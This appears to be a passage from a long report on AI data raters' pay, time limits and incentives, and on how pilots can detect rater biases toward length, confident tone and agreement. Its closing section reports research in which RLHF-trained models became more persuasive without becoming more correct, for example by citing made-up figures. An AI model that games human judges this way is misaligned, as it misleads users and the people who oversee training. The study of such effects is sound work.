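A piece rate works as advertised only if the platform pays it in full and on time. The Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks workers in the Philippines for *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (2023), and all but two said that the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. One worker, Charisse, spent four hours on a task that was supposed to pay $2 and got 30 cents. Jackie expected $50 for three days' work and got $12. Benz had accumulated more than $150 when Remotasks removed him, and he never received it.

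A Scale spokesperson, Anna Franko, told the newspaper that delays or interruptions were "exceedingly rare", that the pay system was continually improving, and that specialists reviewed pay disputes. Thirty-six interviews can't establish how often payments failed across a platform with 240,000 workers. But her claim that delays were rare is hard to reconcile with what the reporters found in Remotasks' internal messaging system. Supervisors there commonly posted notices of late or missing payments, and some projects had several in one month.

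Some withheld pay was a form of quality control. Workers said that a task passed through several levels of review, and that after a rejection they might have to redo it, receive as little as 2 percent of the fee, or get nothing. Withholding pay gives raters a reason to be careful if reviewers reject only careless work and explain why. But some supervisors at Remotasks gave no reason, and raters can't avoid seemingly random rejections by taking more care. If a quarter of finished tasks go unpaid, a $2.50 task is worth about $1.88 on average, and the rater has to finish a third more of them to earn the same amount.

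Much of this work was image labelling, although some of the Filipino workers edited text for language models. The complaints later spread to Outlier, which mainly handles chatbot work. Inc.'s *‘It’s a Scam.’ Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI’s Subsidiary* reports that members of an Outlier forum on Reddit described trouble getting paid in 2024. It also describes a New York journalist who received recruiting messages for Outlier offering $21 an hour, then $40, then $25.

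Piece rates on Remotasks can still be tiny. In *El costo oculto de la IA en Camerún* (la diaria, 2026), a student in Cameroon who outlines cars and pedestrians in images says four hours of work might bring in 500 CFA francs, less than one euro. In 2023 Scale said on its website that it was "proud to pay rates at a living wage". SOMO cites a 2025 report in which Filipino workers who labelled self-driving-car data for Scale said they earned less than the legal minimum.

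### Shrinking task times

Google's chatbot projects are well-known examples of short time limits for raters. In July 2023 Bloomberg interviewed workers at Appen and Accenture who rated answers by Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, and obtained their training documents. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that some tasks allowed as little as three minutes and that pay started at $14 an hour, or 70 cents for a three-minute task. In some cases the guidelines told raters to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked whether Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, was helpful and true. The article includes no reply from Google or either vendor.

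Google had asked raters for a quick impression, which they could give in three minutes, so the short time limit was at least consistent with the instructions. The danger is that someone later uses those ratings as evidence that Bard's medical answers were accurate.

The second example is GlobalLogic, where one rater said her timer fell from 30 minutes a task to 15 six months into the job. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. Both accounts come from The Guardian's 2025 investigation, which Casilli reprints. The two women may have been doing different work, so their accounts don't establish a single cut from 30 minutes to ten, although people sometimes combine them that way.

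Reading two 500-word responses takes a little over four minutes at 240 words a minute. A 30-minute limit leaves about 26 minutes for checking and deciding, a 15-minute limit leaves about 11, and a ten-minute limit leaves less than six. Halving the limit from 30 minutes to 15 cuts the time for checking and deciding by more than half, because the reading time stays the same.

A third GlobalLogic rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than speed and that there was no time limit. Within days, team leaders were asking why she had spent an hour on a task. Two months later, while she was working on subjects that included chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was putting out.

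GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google told The Guardian that suppliers employ the raters. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports a similar response from Google, which said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions. Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025 and then told at least one remaining team that its workload would rise. The reporting doesn't establish whether Google or GlobalLogic shortened the timers. To know whether its ratings are reliable, a lab needs to find out who sets the raters' time limits, even if a supplier legally employs them.

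Time limits for expert work are longer, but vendors cut those too. In *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza describes a retail expert at Mercor who had to write requests for inventory dashboards that an AI model couldn't fulfil. Her target fell from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half. At an illustrative $40 an hour, her pay per task would have dropped from $320 to $140. She turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to write requests they couldn't handle, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The customer was paying for human expertise but got requests written with chatbots, which nobody could have detected from the recorded hours.

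Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, demands rose while time and pay fell. Chris, another Mercor worker, sometimes saw people admit in Slack that they had exceeded the time target on a difficult task, and they were gone the next day. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that contract work can pause or end at any time as the client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. She addressed the complaints about unstable work, but not the complaint that three and a half hours was too short.

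### A bonus for 200 tasks in a day

DiPLab, a Paris research group that Casilli co-directs, published a study of Outlier in October 2026 with Reversing.Works, a team that investigates how work platforms' software behaves. La Nación reports that the lead researcher, Thomas Le Bonniec, spoke to 35 European contributors in 12 countries, who also shared their computers' network traffic. More than half were under 30, and almost all had a degree. They earned an average of €1,214 a month on the platform, but the amounts ranged from barely €100 to more than €4,000. Many got 70 to 100 percent of their income there.

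Le Bonniec told Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. The bonus figures come from the interviews, not from network traffic, which can show what a platform records about its workers.

A rater working a ten-hour day would have three minutes for each of the 200 tasks, and one working all 24 hours would have 7.2. Neither article specifies what the tasks were. Three minutes is plenty for labelling a sentence but very little for the job described in Outlier's general instructions, which is to read a conversation, evaluate two responses, pick the better one and justify the choice.

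The bonus also puts the most pressure on raters at the end of the day. A $100 bonus for 200 tasks averages 50 cents a task. But a rater who has finished 190 tasks gets the whole $100 for completing ten more, or $10 a task, and nothing extra for completing nine. With half an hour left, checking a doubtful claim could cost the rater the bonus, which may be more than they earned all morning. A lab that uses such bonuses should expect the last few dozen records before the threshold to be the worst, and can check for this if each record has a time stamp.

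Scale called the claims about Outlier "unfounded and inaccurate" when privacy complaints followed the study, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It said contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task and that the rates reflect skills, location and project details. A volume bonus can also be disclosed in advance, and a rater who knows what 200 tasks will pay has a strong reason to hurry.

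### The multitask argument

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured parts can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may neglect their students' curiosity. A vendor can count a rater's finished comparisons but usually can't see how carefully the rater made them.

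In a simple version of the model, v is visible output above a comfortable pace, and h is hidden care. The rater earns b for each unit of v. Nobody pays for h, but the rater has a personal motive for it, m, such as pride in the work. Effort has a cost:

cost = (v² + h²)/2 + cvh

The squares mean that each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. The number c measures how much speed and care get in each other's way. If c is above zero, being careful is more tiring for someone who is already working fast. The rater chooses v and h to make bv + mh − cost as large as possible. At the best point, a little more of either kind of effort would bring in exactly what it costs:

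b = v + ch

m = h + cv

The first equation gives v = b − ch. Putting that into the second gives the amount of care:

h = (m − cb)/(1 − c²)

The same steps give v = (b − cm)/(1 − c²). These formulas hold when c is between −1 and 1 and neither kind of effort comes out negative. With m = 1 and c = 0.5, the results are:

| Pay for visible output, b | Visible output, v | Hidden care, h |
|---|---|---|
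| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Raising b from 0.5 to 1 lowers care from 1 to 0.67, even though the rater is no less conscientious. The vendor sees output rise but has no sign that care has fallen.

Target times have the same effect even when pay is hourly. The second equation rearranges to h = m − cv, so any pressure that raises v lowers h. A rater who must produce 1.33 units to keep the job supplies 0.33 units of care, the same as one who produces that much for a piece rate of 1.5. Switching from piece rates to hourly pay therefore protects care only if the vendor also stops removing people for being slow.

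The argument holds only if speed and care compete. If c is zero, h equals m at any piece rate. If c is negative, paying for output increases care, which could happen if raters who read the guidelines properly then work faster. Under a tight deadline c is probably positive, since a minute spent on one pair isn't available for the next.

It also fails if the buyer can measure care and pay for it. Adding a reward g for each unit of care h changes the formula to h = (m + g − cb)/(1 − c²). With b at 1, a g of 0.25 brings care back to 1, though output drops from 0.67 to 0.5. Raters with no motive of their own to take care would be just as careless on an hourly wage, so a piece rate doesn't reduce their care.

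The model also treats m as fixed, but pay may change it. If raters took a higher piece rate as a sign of respect and m rose from 1 to 1.25, care would stay at 1 even with b at 1.

### What experiments on pay have found

Most experiments on crowd work have not found the damage that the model predicts. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk different amounts per task. According to a review by Mao and colleagues, higher pay got more tasks done but didn't improve their quality. One explanation is that people who are paid more also come to think the work is worth more, so they feel no better paid. A lab that raises its piece rate from $2 to $3 may therefore get the work done faster without improving its quality.

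Mason and Watts also found that workers put in more effort when they were paid only after finishing a bundle of tasks than when they were paid for each one. Those workers were free to turn down the bundle, so the finding may not hold for raters who have to meet a daily quota to keep an income.

The largest direct test was *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* (Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2019), which recruited 2,700 experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk to type out fragments of Latin text, printed in an old typeface, for ten minutes. Everyone got $2. Some got nothing more, some got 1 cent per fragment, and some got 5 cents. Nobody lost money for mistakes. Both piece rates raised output by a similar amount, and neither made the transcriptions less accurate. Workers who typed more were slightly more accurate.

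Fest and colleagues told some of the workers that all work would be approved automatically, and this made no difference, so the workers were probably not just protecting the approval ratings they need to get other jobs. Fest and colleagues suggest that online workers take some pride in doing a decent job. In the model, m may be large and c close to zero, at least over ten minutes of work.

The experiment offers only limited reassurance about preference data. The workers earned an average of $2.80, of which $2 was guaranteed, while a rater on a pure piece rate has no guaranteed pay. The researchers admitted only people with at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98 percent. A transcription is also either right or wrong, so anyone who has the original can check it. Fest and colleagues cite a field study of Chinese factory workers by Hong and colleagues that strongly supports the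 multitask argument. Hong and colleagues thought the important difference was that the employer in their study couldn't observe quality.

Preference rating probably falls between the two. A researcher can easily check whether a rater was careful when one answer says that Paris is in Germany. But if the answers differ in how honestly they convey uncertainty, a careless choice may look the same as a thoughtful one, as in the factories. Piece rates are therefore most likely to do harm on the comparisons for which a lab needs human judgement.

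Mao and colleagues' experiment with star graphs comes closer to that situation, because the dips could be hard to see even for someone who was trying. The researchers paid workers roughly the same amount under each scheme and never tied pay to accuracy. Quality and time spent still differed significantly between schemes, and the researchers concluded that a buyer can trade accuracy for speed by choosing a different scheme. Many workers also said they had stopped because they worried about the quality of their work, which again suggests that money wasn't their only motive.

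None of these experiments reproduced the pressure in the reported cases. Fest and colleagues asked some workers to try to complete at least 25 fragments, with no penalty for falling short. The request had no significant effect on output or accuracy, and among workers who received it, piece rates no longer raised output. A target backed by removal from the project could have very different effects.

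In a 2013 experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun, also summarised by Mao and colleagues, workers could earn extra for good work. The size of the reward didn't affect quality by itself, but quality rose when the reward went up during a session and fell when it went down. This is relevant to the pay cuts at Mercor. Katya, the content marketer Dzieza describes, wrote rubrics there and moved to a nearly identical project that paid $8 an hour less and gave her the same amount of time, but also required her to find prompts the model would fail on. A lab comparing rubrics from the two projects might see a drop in quality caused by the pay cut and wrongly blame the prompts.

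### Paying for quality directly

If paying for volume is risky, a lab can pay for quality instead. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) found that bonuses for good work improved proofreading on Mechanical Turk. Bonuses didn't help with every kind of task, but where they did, the exact standard workers had to reach made little difference, according to the abstract, so a buyer doesn't have to set it perfectly. The paper also found that workers on flat pay may act as if pay depended on quality, because they know the buyer can reject bad work. This may be one reason experiments find so little harm from piece rates.

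With preference data, it is hard to decide what counts as good. Mao and colleagues mention a comparison of 14 incentive schemes. The two that produced better work tied a worker's pay to the responses of other workers. Used on preference data, such a scheme would reward raters for guessing what most other raters will choose. If most raters like long answers, a rater who notices that the long answer is wrong would lose money by choosing the other one.

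In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study bonuses based on gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that a buyer mixes in with the rest. In their model, a company can inspect only a limited number of a rater's answers and pays a bonus if those answers pass a statistical test. They conclude that gold questions should look like ordinary tasks and have answers the company is very sure of. In experiments with human preference data, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell raters to give a particular response.

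Both conditions follow from the multitask problem. Raters have to be careful with every question unless they can recognise the gold ones, in which case they can rush through the rest. But because gold questions need certain answers, the bonus rewards care mainly on clear cases. A rater could pass every gold question and still choose hastily between two answers that differ only in how well they express doubt.

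The bonus also has to be large relative to the extra time that careful checking takes. Suppose 10 of 200 pairs contain a factual error, checking a pair takes ten minutes, and the lab pays $10 for each error found. The rater doesn't know which ten pairs have errors, so finding them all means checking all 200, which takes about 33 hours and earns a $100 bonus, or $3 an hour. With a piece rate of $2.50 per pair, a careful rater would earn $18 an hour in total, while one who spends three minutes on each pair and misses every error would earn $50. A gold-question bonus on top of a piece rate can't offset that difference unless it is many times larger, or unless raters who fail the questions lose the job.

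### Why vendors cut times

A vendor usually quotes a price before anyone knows how long the work will take. Suppose it offers comparisons at $10 each, expecting raters paid $30 an hour to take ten minutes on each. Wages come to $5 per comparison, and the other $5 covers recruitment, review, overheads and profit. After the first batch, the lab asks raters to also check the sources, and each comparison now takes 15 minutes. Wages rise to $7.50 per comparison, so over 100,000 comparisons the vendor has $250,000 less than it planned for its other costs and profit.

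The vendor can ask the lab for more money, cut raters' pay to $20 an hour, or leave the ten-minute target as it is. Asking for more money risks the contract, and cutting pay angers raters, who will see the cut. Leaving the target alone changes neither the lab's invoice nor the raters' hourly rate, but raters check fewer sources. People across the industry described this pattern to Dzieza.

Competition makes it harder for vendors to ask their customers for more. About half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Former managers told Dzieza that vendors often treat workers well at first, then let conditions worsen as they compete for those contracts. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, draws on SOMO's research to argue that large customers influence working conditions by cutting costs and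 demanding tight deadlines, even when they employ none of the workers.

Customers sometimes shorten the time limits themselves. Victoria, the communications expert in Bianet's article, said the AI lab behind her project drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and tasks that ran over went unpaid. Meanwhile, the number of workers tripled. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but found only three hours of work in her last two weeks combined. Overhiring costs vendors little because they don't pay contractors to wait. Raters who have waited days for work are unlikely to risk their place by taking too long over a task.

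Vendors can also have legitimate reasons to shorten a time target. Raters get faster with practice, so times from the first week overstate what they will need in the second month. Some raters do inflate their hours, and companies say they need monitoring software to count hours accurately and catch cheating. But if raters are getting faster with practice, their recorded times should fall before the target changes. If a vendor cuts the target first and the times fall afterward, nobody can tell whether raters became more skilled, skipped the checks or worked with the timer off.

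### What a longer limit costs

Doubling the time limit doesn't double the price, because the lab pays for the average time and only some comparisons need the maximum. If 80 percent of comparisons take six minutes and the other 20 percent take 20 minutes to check properly, the average is 8.8 minutes. If raters earn $30 an hour and the vendor charges twice that, each comparison costs an average of $8.80. A strict ten-minute limit would cut the hard comparisons to ten minutes, lowering the average to 6.8 minutes and the price to $6.80.

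The strict limit saves $200,000 on an order of 100,000 comparisons, but it gives raters only half the time they need for 20,000 hard pairs. For the same $680,000, the lab could buy about 77,000 comparisons without rushing anyone. The smaller dataset is probably better for research on honesty, because more data won't correct a habit raters share of trusting whatever sounds confident.

The lab can ask for a contract that pays raters their full hourly rate up to a time limit that almost every pair fits within, perhaps 30 minutes in this example. A rater who reaches the limit should be able to submit the task as unresolved and still get paid. The vendor will reasonably worry about people who take 30 minutes over everything. It can compare how long different raters spend on the same pairs and talk to anyone who is consistently slow, which is fairer than cutting everyone's time. The contract should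 also rule out volume bonuses and require the lab's consent before the vendor changes a target. With these terms and the repricing clause, the vendor can recover the cost of a changed specification without cutting raters' time.

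## Piloting the task to find out what raters attend to

A user asks a chatbot how many bones an adult has. One answer gives the standard figure, 206, in a confident, neatly laid-out paragraph of 120 words. The other says "I think it's 208." Most raters will pick the first, as a researcher measuring accuracy would hope. But raters who favor long answers, a confident tone or a tidy layout would pick it too. The vendor's table doesn't show which raters chose it for accuracy, and their choices would differ from the others' only when the longer, more confident answer is wrong.

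A lab can run a pilot to find out what raters attend to before it pays for 100,000 comparisons. The pilot should use the guidelines, pay and time limits planned for production, and raters the vendor would ordinarily assign. If the vendor picks its twenty most careful raters, the results will describe only those twenty.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

The most direct test is to change one thing about an answer and see whether raters' choices change. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *JudgmentBench*. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The lawyers picked the better document 66.9 percent of the time. But the better document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs, so it's impossible to tell from their choices whether the lawyers were rewarding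 quality or length.

The researchers then reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent document and generated a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs and picked the excellent document 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent in the original pairs.

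To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, then:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3 points, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. If the documents were equally long, the lawyers would pick the excellent one about 57 percent of the time. About two thirds of the original preference was associated with length. The remaining third reflects everything else, but with only twelve lawyers, that share could be anywhere from 6 to 57 percent.

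As Yang and colleagues point out, this isn't necessarily a bias. If a longer legal memo covers an exception that the short one missed, the weaker document really did improve. A buyer can run a cleaner test by adding sentences that carry no information, such as a restatement of the question, and having a researcher confirm that the substance hasn't changed. But obvious padding may annoy raters, and the test would then understate how much they like length that looks useful.

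Length doesn't always matter this much. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people had a consistent but modest tendency to choose longer responses, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence individually. It compared chosen and rejected responses without altering any, so it can't isolate the effect of length. A lab can't rely on a figure from either study and has to measure the effect on its own task.

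Planted errors need a different layout. If raters see two answers that are identical except that one gives the correct figure, 206, and the other gives 208, they will notice the difference and look it up. In production, they would have to find the error unaided among other differences. The lab can instead pair both versions with the same third answer and show each pair to different raters. If raters pick the answer 60 percent of the time when it gives 206 and 58 percent when it gives 208, the error lowers its win rate by only two points. Detecting a ten-point drop reliably takes roughly 400 ratings of each version, spread over many questions and raters, or about $8,000 at $10 a rating.

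Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted how many factual errors they reported. A lab therefore can't fix the problem just by asking raters to mark errors as well as choose an answer, because tone affects both.

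For research on honesty, the pilot needs some pairs in which a confident tone is justified and some in which it isn't. Raters who choose the confident version in both kinds of pair, or the hedged version in both, are responding to tone.

Researchers can also change the user's message and keep the answers the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data in 2023 and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. To test for this, researchers could show some raters the question about bones as it stands and show others the same question with "I'm fairly sure it's 208" added. If more raters in the second group than in the first prefer the answer that says 208, the second group is rewarding agreement.

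*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) used a similar method to spot careless raters. People saw conversations with different amounts of time between messages and decided whether the model should answer at once or first look up current information. A lookup can only become more sensible as time passes, so the researchers filtered out people who wanted one after a short gap but not after a much longer one. Errors of different sizes would serve the same purpose, since a rater who rejects 208 bones but accepts 260 probably isn't reading the numbers.

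Raters will change some of their choices even when the responses stay the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for exact figures, but a pilot needs some unchanged repeats. If 40 percent of slight preferences change after researchers add 100 words, the extra words may have had no effect. If length did affect the choices, more of them would change towards the longer answer than away from it.

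### The same pairs under short and long time limits

Raters may miss an error because they didn't have time to check, or because they wouldn't have checked even with more time. A second test distinguishes these causes by giving raters the same pairs under different time limits.

The time raters have probably affects what they attend to. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews research in psychology and behavioural economics in which people who judged quickly tended to rely on obvious cues such as fluency and coherence, while those who reflected could also weigh later consequences. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with sufficient time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information. Participants weren't choosing between chatbot answers, so the results apply to preference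 data only by analogy.

In the same experiment, people with sufficient time who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0 percent on judging trustworthiness, while those without one scored 44.3 percent. A pilot should therefore record whether raters used a chatbot, because a longer time limit may otherwise just give them time to ask one.

Extra time also helps only if raters use it. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could spend up to 20 minutes on a comparison, but their median time was 1.9 minutes. In half the pairs, one document was longer than the other by about 600 words or more, and the extra words alone take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The lawyers saw each document in two pairs, so they didn't have to read everything afresh, but many of them probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues suggest that favouring longer documents may partly explain why comparisons were so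 quick.

In a simple version of the test, 40 raters each judge 60 pairs, half with a limit of three minutes per pair and half with a limit of 15. The lab randomly assigns the limits for each rater, so every pair gets judged under both. It pays by the hour, since a rater on a piece rate would lose money by using the longer limit. If everyone used all their time, the test would take 360 hours and cost about $21,600 at $60 an hour, including the vendor's share.

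If raters reject 55 percent of the wrong answers in three minutes and 80 percent in 15, the short limit is causing many of the mistakes, which is a strong argument for a longer one. If they reject 55 percent under both limits, more time won't help, and the lab should look at how long they spent when they had 15 minutes. Raters who stopped after four minutes probably didn't think checking was part of the job, which the guidelines can correct. Raters who used all 15 minutes and still missed the errors may need better sources or more expertise.

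A time limit that works at the start of the day may be too short after six hours of rating. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, and agreement between the labellers fell. The trend was clear for two of the three. The researchers took this as a sign that people were labelling with little thought, although a run of similar texts could have the same effect.

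The measure also works for comparisons. If the lab randomises which answer appears on the left, a careful rater will choose left and right about equally often, in runs that average two. A rater whose runs grow from two to four over an afternoon has probably begun to favour one side.

Fatigue could also push raters towards a particular kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no experiment to support this, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of judgements come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer. This shifts the whole dataset by three points (0.2 × 15). A pilot can check for this effect by placing similar pairs at the beginning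 and end of a working day.

### How many words outweigh a factual error

Pairs of answers that differ only in length show whether length affects raters' choices. A regression on ordinary pairs, which differ in several ways at once, estimates how much length matters relative to correctness. Researchers measure the features of both answers in each pair and fit a formula that predicts raters' choices from the differences.

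Let c be 1 if answer A is correct and B is wrong, −1 if it's the other way round, and 0 if they are equally correct. Let w be the number of extra words in A, in hundreds. Suppose the fitted formula is:

log(chance of A / chance of B) = 0.8c + 0.5w

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when raters are equally likely to pick either answer. It equals the gap between two scores in Bradley and Terry's formula, but the regression splits that gap into parts. Being correct adds 0.8, and every extra 100 words adds 0.5. If the wrong answer is 160 words longer, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0, so the extra length cancels out the factual error.

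| The correct answer is | Log-odds of picking it | Chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|
| 160 words longer | 1.6 | 83% |
| the same length | 0.8 | 69% |
| 160 words shorter | 0 | 50% |
| 300 words shorter | −0.7 | 33% |

A lab that tested only the first row would conclude that its raters were good at spotting errors.

The 160-word figure is less exact than it looks because it is one estimate divided by another. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are unrelated, the 95 percent range is roughly 90 to 230 words.

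It also assumes that each additional word has the same effect. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers picked the better document 64.0 percent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length, and 65.7 percent in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded to which document was longer and hardly at all to how much longer it was. A formula with a fixed bonus for the longer answer would fit such raters better, since 20 extra words might sway them as much as 300. The regression should include both the fixed bonus and the per-word term.

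The bigger problem is that good features tend to occur together. A regression on the original *JudgmentBench* pairs could hardly have separated quality from length, since the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of them. Researchers can fix this by adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better, ideally until these make up about half the set.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, ran a regression of this kind on 5,168 comparisons by clinicians, who had also scored both answers on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features predict choices no better than a coin toss and 1 if they predict them perfectly. It was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness, and 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, which the study calls surface features. Whether an answer refused or told the user to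 seek help explained almost nothing.

The paper makes too much of the slight lead for surface features. All the features together reached only 0.731, because accurate answers also tended to be clear and complete. Surface features therefore add about 0.18 to what accuracy and harmlessness already explain, and accuracy and harmlessness add about 0.14 to what surface features explain. The other 0.41 could be due to either group. It is also odd to call completeness superficial in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign can hurt someone. The clinicians also supplied the feature scores themselves, so a clinician who liked an answer may have scored it higher on every feature.

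The clinicians' choices rarely contradicted their own scores. They chose the answer they had scored as less accurate in 2.1 percent of comparisons and the one they had scored as less harmless in 4.0 percent. But in another 37 percent they had given both answers the same score for accuracy, so something else must have decided the choice. That is sensible if both answers are right and one is clearer. Still, a lab can't treat each choice as a judgment about accuracy, even when the raters are doctors.

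The study's comparison of whole models is less convincing because the models had answered different mixes of questions. The model that clinicians preferred most got a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, against 7.2 percent for the runner-up. The results from clinicians and lawyers do show that a pilot is still needed when the raters are experts. Half of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had at least ten years' experience, and most of their preference was still associated with length.

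### Written reasons and time logs

Asking raters why they chose an answer is easier, but it gives weaker evidence of what caused the choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required a reason of 10 to 50 words with every choice. Such reasons can reveal a misread instruction, but a rater who was drawn to the longer answer will probably call it "more thorough", and may believe it.

Reasons become more informative when the researchers know what is in the pair. Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 60 percent of pairs with a planted error. That sounds as if most of them noticed the error. But if only 20 percent noticed it and the other 80 percent chose at random, half of those 80 would be right by luck, and the total would again be 60. If k is the share who notice:

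share correct = k + (1 − k)/2

The researcher can compare this estimate with the reasons raters give. If about a fifth of raters mention the wrong number, the reasons match the estimate. If three fifths mention accuracy but hardly anyone mentions the wrong number, most are probably giving the reason they think the lab wants to hear.

Time logs have a different weakness, which is that removing raters for being fast may remove good ones. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each rated 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading both stories at 240 words a minute takes 225 seconds, so the fastest person either read more than twice as fast as that or skimmed. Yet leaving out this person's ratings changed the results about as much as leaving out those of some much slower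 people.

Long task times are no more reliable as evidence of care. One record in *JudgmentBench* lasted 54 hours, presumably because a lawyer had left the page open. Time logs are most useful alongside planted errors, which help show whether a rater who takes 100 seconds is simply fast or is missing errors and should be spoken to.

### What training does with a blind spot

Suppose the pilot finds that invented statistics easily fool raters, but only 2 percent of the chatbot's answers contain one. If the lab only wanted to measure the current chatbot, it could reasonably ignore this weakness, because it affects at most 2 percent of the answers. The same weakness can do much more damage when the lab uses the ratings for training.

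If raters reward invented statistics, the reward model will probably do the same. When the chatbot happens to invent one, the answer gets a high score, and training makes similar answers more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the chatbot having any notion of deceiving people, because training favors answers that score well, whether they are right or only look right to raters.

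The effect can be very large. Suppose an invented statistic raises an answer's reward by 0.5 points and the answers are otherwise equally good. The best strategy then multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(0.5 / β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. With the heaviest penalty Stiennon and colleagues used (β = 0.35), the share of answers with an invented statistic would rise from 2 percent to about 8 percent. With the penalty from their main runs (β = 0.05), it would rise above 99 percent, although real training stops short of that optimum.

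Reranking has a milder version of the same problem. If a chatbot writes eight candidates, as Sparrow did, there is about a 15 percent chance that at least one contains an invented statistic (1 − 0.98⁸). If that candidate always scores highest, users will see invented statistics about seven times as often as they would without reranking.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, and earned $3 if they judged correctly and $1.50 otherwise. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,750 words, which take around 16 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge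 a program and could run their own tests on it.

After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work, but the models were hardly more correct. The table shows how often people accepted incorrect work.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
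| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' wrong answers had become more persuasive. One cited made-up economic figures, and a rater approved it because of them. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote and were also harder to read. The students made more mistakes on programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540).

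*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard reference for the danger of optimising against human judgement, but its training setup had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was right. The chatbot saw only the beginning of each passage. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases this didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the best the chatbot could do was make its answer sound convincing.

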